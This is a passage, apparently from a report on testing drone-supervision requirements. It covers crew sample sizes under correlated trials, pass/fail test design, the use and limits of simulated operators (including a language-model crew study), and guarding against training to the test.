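A program office should therefore try out its measures before the test. For the alert requirement, testers could fly a few missions with the repetition switched off. If crews handle just as many alerts as they do with it on, either the measure is too insensitive or the repetition makes no difference, and the office needs to find out which. Crone also lists criteria that earlier researchers used to choose measures, such as reliability, cost and whether the measure disturbs the task. The prediction test disturbs the task by pausing the simulation,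 so it needs its own missions.

### How many crews to test

As in the Patriot example, 59 independent trials without a failure give testers 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 5 percent. But trials by the same crew usually aren't independent, because a crew that misunderstands the display will probably make the same mistake again. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials the results are worth:

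effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number per crew and r is the within-crew correlation. If r is 0, it makes no difference which crew does a trial. If r is 1, a crew gets the same result every time.

Suppose six crews each face ten alerts and r is 0.3. The 60 trials are equivalent to 60/3.7, or about 16, independent trials. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17 percent. A program office that ignored the clustering would report a limit of less than 5 percent.

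More alerts for the same crews would hardly help. However many trials a crew does, it is never worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3, independent ones, so six crews could not bring the limit below 14 percent. To get it below 5 percent without any failures, testers would need:

| Alerts per crew | Crews | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 3 | 32 | 96 |
| 5 | 26 | 130 |
| 10 | 22 | 220 |
| Unlimited | 18 | – |

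The formula is an approximation. If crews' failure rates follow a beta distribution, another common assumption, the limit for the 60 trials is about 11 percent, and 14 crews with ten alerts each would be enough. Six crews are too few on either assumption. The correlation has to be estimated from earlier trials, because a test without failures cannot show how failures cluster.

The problem is worst for the cap on vehicles. Eight drones generate about 200 requests an hour, so one crew could produce a large sample of requests in a morning, but the test would still have sampled only one crew.

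Each crew can take the takeover test only once, because after the first failure both operators expect another. Since the threshold is 90 percent, 29 crews would be enough if all of them passed.

A test that allows no failures can often reject a good system. If crews mishandle only 2 percent of alerts, well within the requirement, they have just a 30 percent chance of completing 59 independent trials without a failure. A test of 181 trials that allows four failures protects equally well against a bad system and would pass the good system in this example 70 percent of the time. Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures beforehand, or they will be tempted to explain away the failures that occur.

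### Where a model can stand in for people

Designers can do much of the testing with an operator model before involving a crew. For example, to choose how often alerts should repeat, they could simulate thousands of missions at intervals of 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds, then test only the best two with people.

To find out which feature matters, a designer should change one feature at a time or simulate the combinations. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) ran five scenarios 50 times each, with five simulated people and five robots. In the "unreliable" scenario, the robots were less reliable than in the baseline, but also less transparent and more autonomous, and people trusted them more at the start. A difference in performance between these two scenarios therefore can't be attributed to reliability alone.

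Models are also good at finding hard scenarios. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) points out that tests with real users cover few environments and few kinds of behaviour. Nikolaidis imagines a robot arm that puts a pot back on the stove after someone has emptied it. The arm works well in every user trial, but in a kitchen where the stove is far away, the person forgets to empty the pot, and the arm reaches its limit and drops the boiling water.

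His method searches for many different failures instead of only the worst one. For the drone crew, testers could draw a grid with the number of drones needing help at once on one axis and the length of distracting radio messages on the other. Software runs some random missions with simulated operators and stores each in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored mission, changes it slightly and runs it again. If the simulated crew does worse than in the mission already stored in its matching cell, the new mission replaces the old one. The finished grid holds a bad case for each combination. Testers discard any that could not happen and give the most worrying ones to real crews. The search can find only failures that the simulated operators can produce. For example, if the simulation leaves out boredom, the search will miss failures that boredom causes after five quiet hours.

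Final acceptance, however, cannot rest on simulation alone. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapons program cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed an operational test, and an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count as one. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) likewise supports using simulation to help design and evaluate an operational test, but not to replace it. A small drone program may fall outside this law, but the reasoning still applies, because the cap of eight drones came from a queueing model and running that model again would not test its assumptions.

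More elaborate simulated crews don't avoid this problem. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, used language models to play the control-room crews in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulation's pass rates on checks of plausibility against the historical record were only 43.5 and 52.6 percent. It closely matched one delay, producing 134.8 minutes compared with 138 in reality, but a hidden moderator program corrected any simulated operator who departed from the expected behaviour, for example by recovering earlier than was historically plausible. The match is therefore weak evidence that the simulation could predict an unknown delay, and a new drone has no historical record towards which a moderator could steer the crew.

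### Training to the test, surprises and cost

Once a service knows the four requirements, its trainers will prepare crews to meet them. Crews should practise takeovers, but it becomes a problem if they memorise the scenarios, much as Patriot crews learned drills. Testers can prevent this by drawing scenarios from a large pool that trainers haven't seen, and can add a few familiar ones to measure how much familiarity helps. If crews handle 96 percent of the familiar alerts and 70 percent of the unfamiliar ones, only the 70 percent should count. Unpredictable tests also encourage better training, since pilots seem to cope better with surprises after practising varied failures without warning than after repeating the same announced ones.

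Behaviour that nobody foresaw is harder to measure. Crone's crews dashed across open ground in full view of the enemy more often when they had the longer-range receiver, because they knew the threat was too far away to fire in time. The exposure measure reflected this tactic, but there were too few data points for a significant result. A rating of whether the crew had chosen the correct procedure was uninformative, because the crew always considered its action correct.

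The specification should therefore include at least one measure of the outcome that doesn't assume any procedure, such as the number of minutes when no drone is watching the convoy. Testers should also run some missions without a script, in which an opposing team tries whatever it likes, and interview the crews afterwards. These missions can reveal a danger serious enough to delay the drone's introduction, and testers can add each new failure to the pool of scenarios. The missions can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the same situations will arise in service.

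The most practical objection is to the size of the test. Twenty-two crews are 44 operators, which may be more than a small program can borrow. For major programs, the law requires operational tests to be paid for from the system's own funds, so a manager who wants to field the system quickly also has a financial reason to keep the test small.

Sharing crews between tests greatly reduces the number needed. Testers can measure requests and alerts in one mission and end it with an unexpected takeover, provided that the crew has supervised drones recently but not practised a takeover for 240 days. The prediction test can follow on another day. The 22 crews would then provide 22 of the 29 takeovers, and the service would need seven more crews solely for the takeover requirement. If it can't find them, 22 takeovers without a failure would still support the conclusion that the failure rate is below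 13 percent.

A program office that can afford only six crews can still learn a lot from them, especially if it uses a model to choose the hardest scenarios. But even if the six crews handle all 60 alerts correctly, the office should tell commanders that crews may mishandle as many as one alert in six. The commanders can decide whether to accept that risk, fly fewer drones or pay for more crews.
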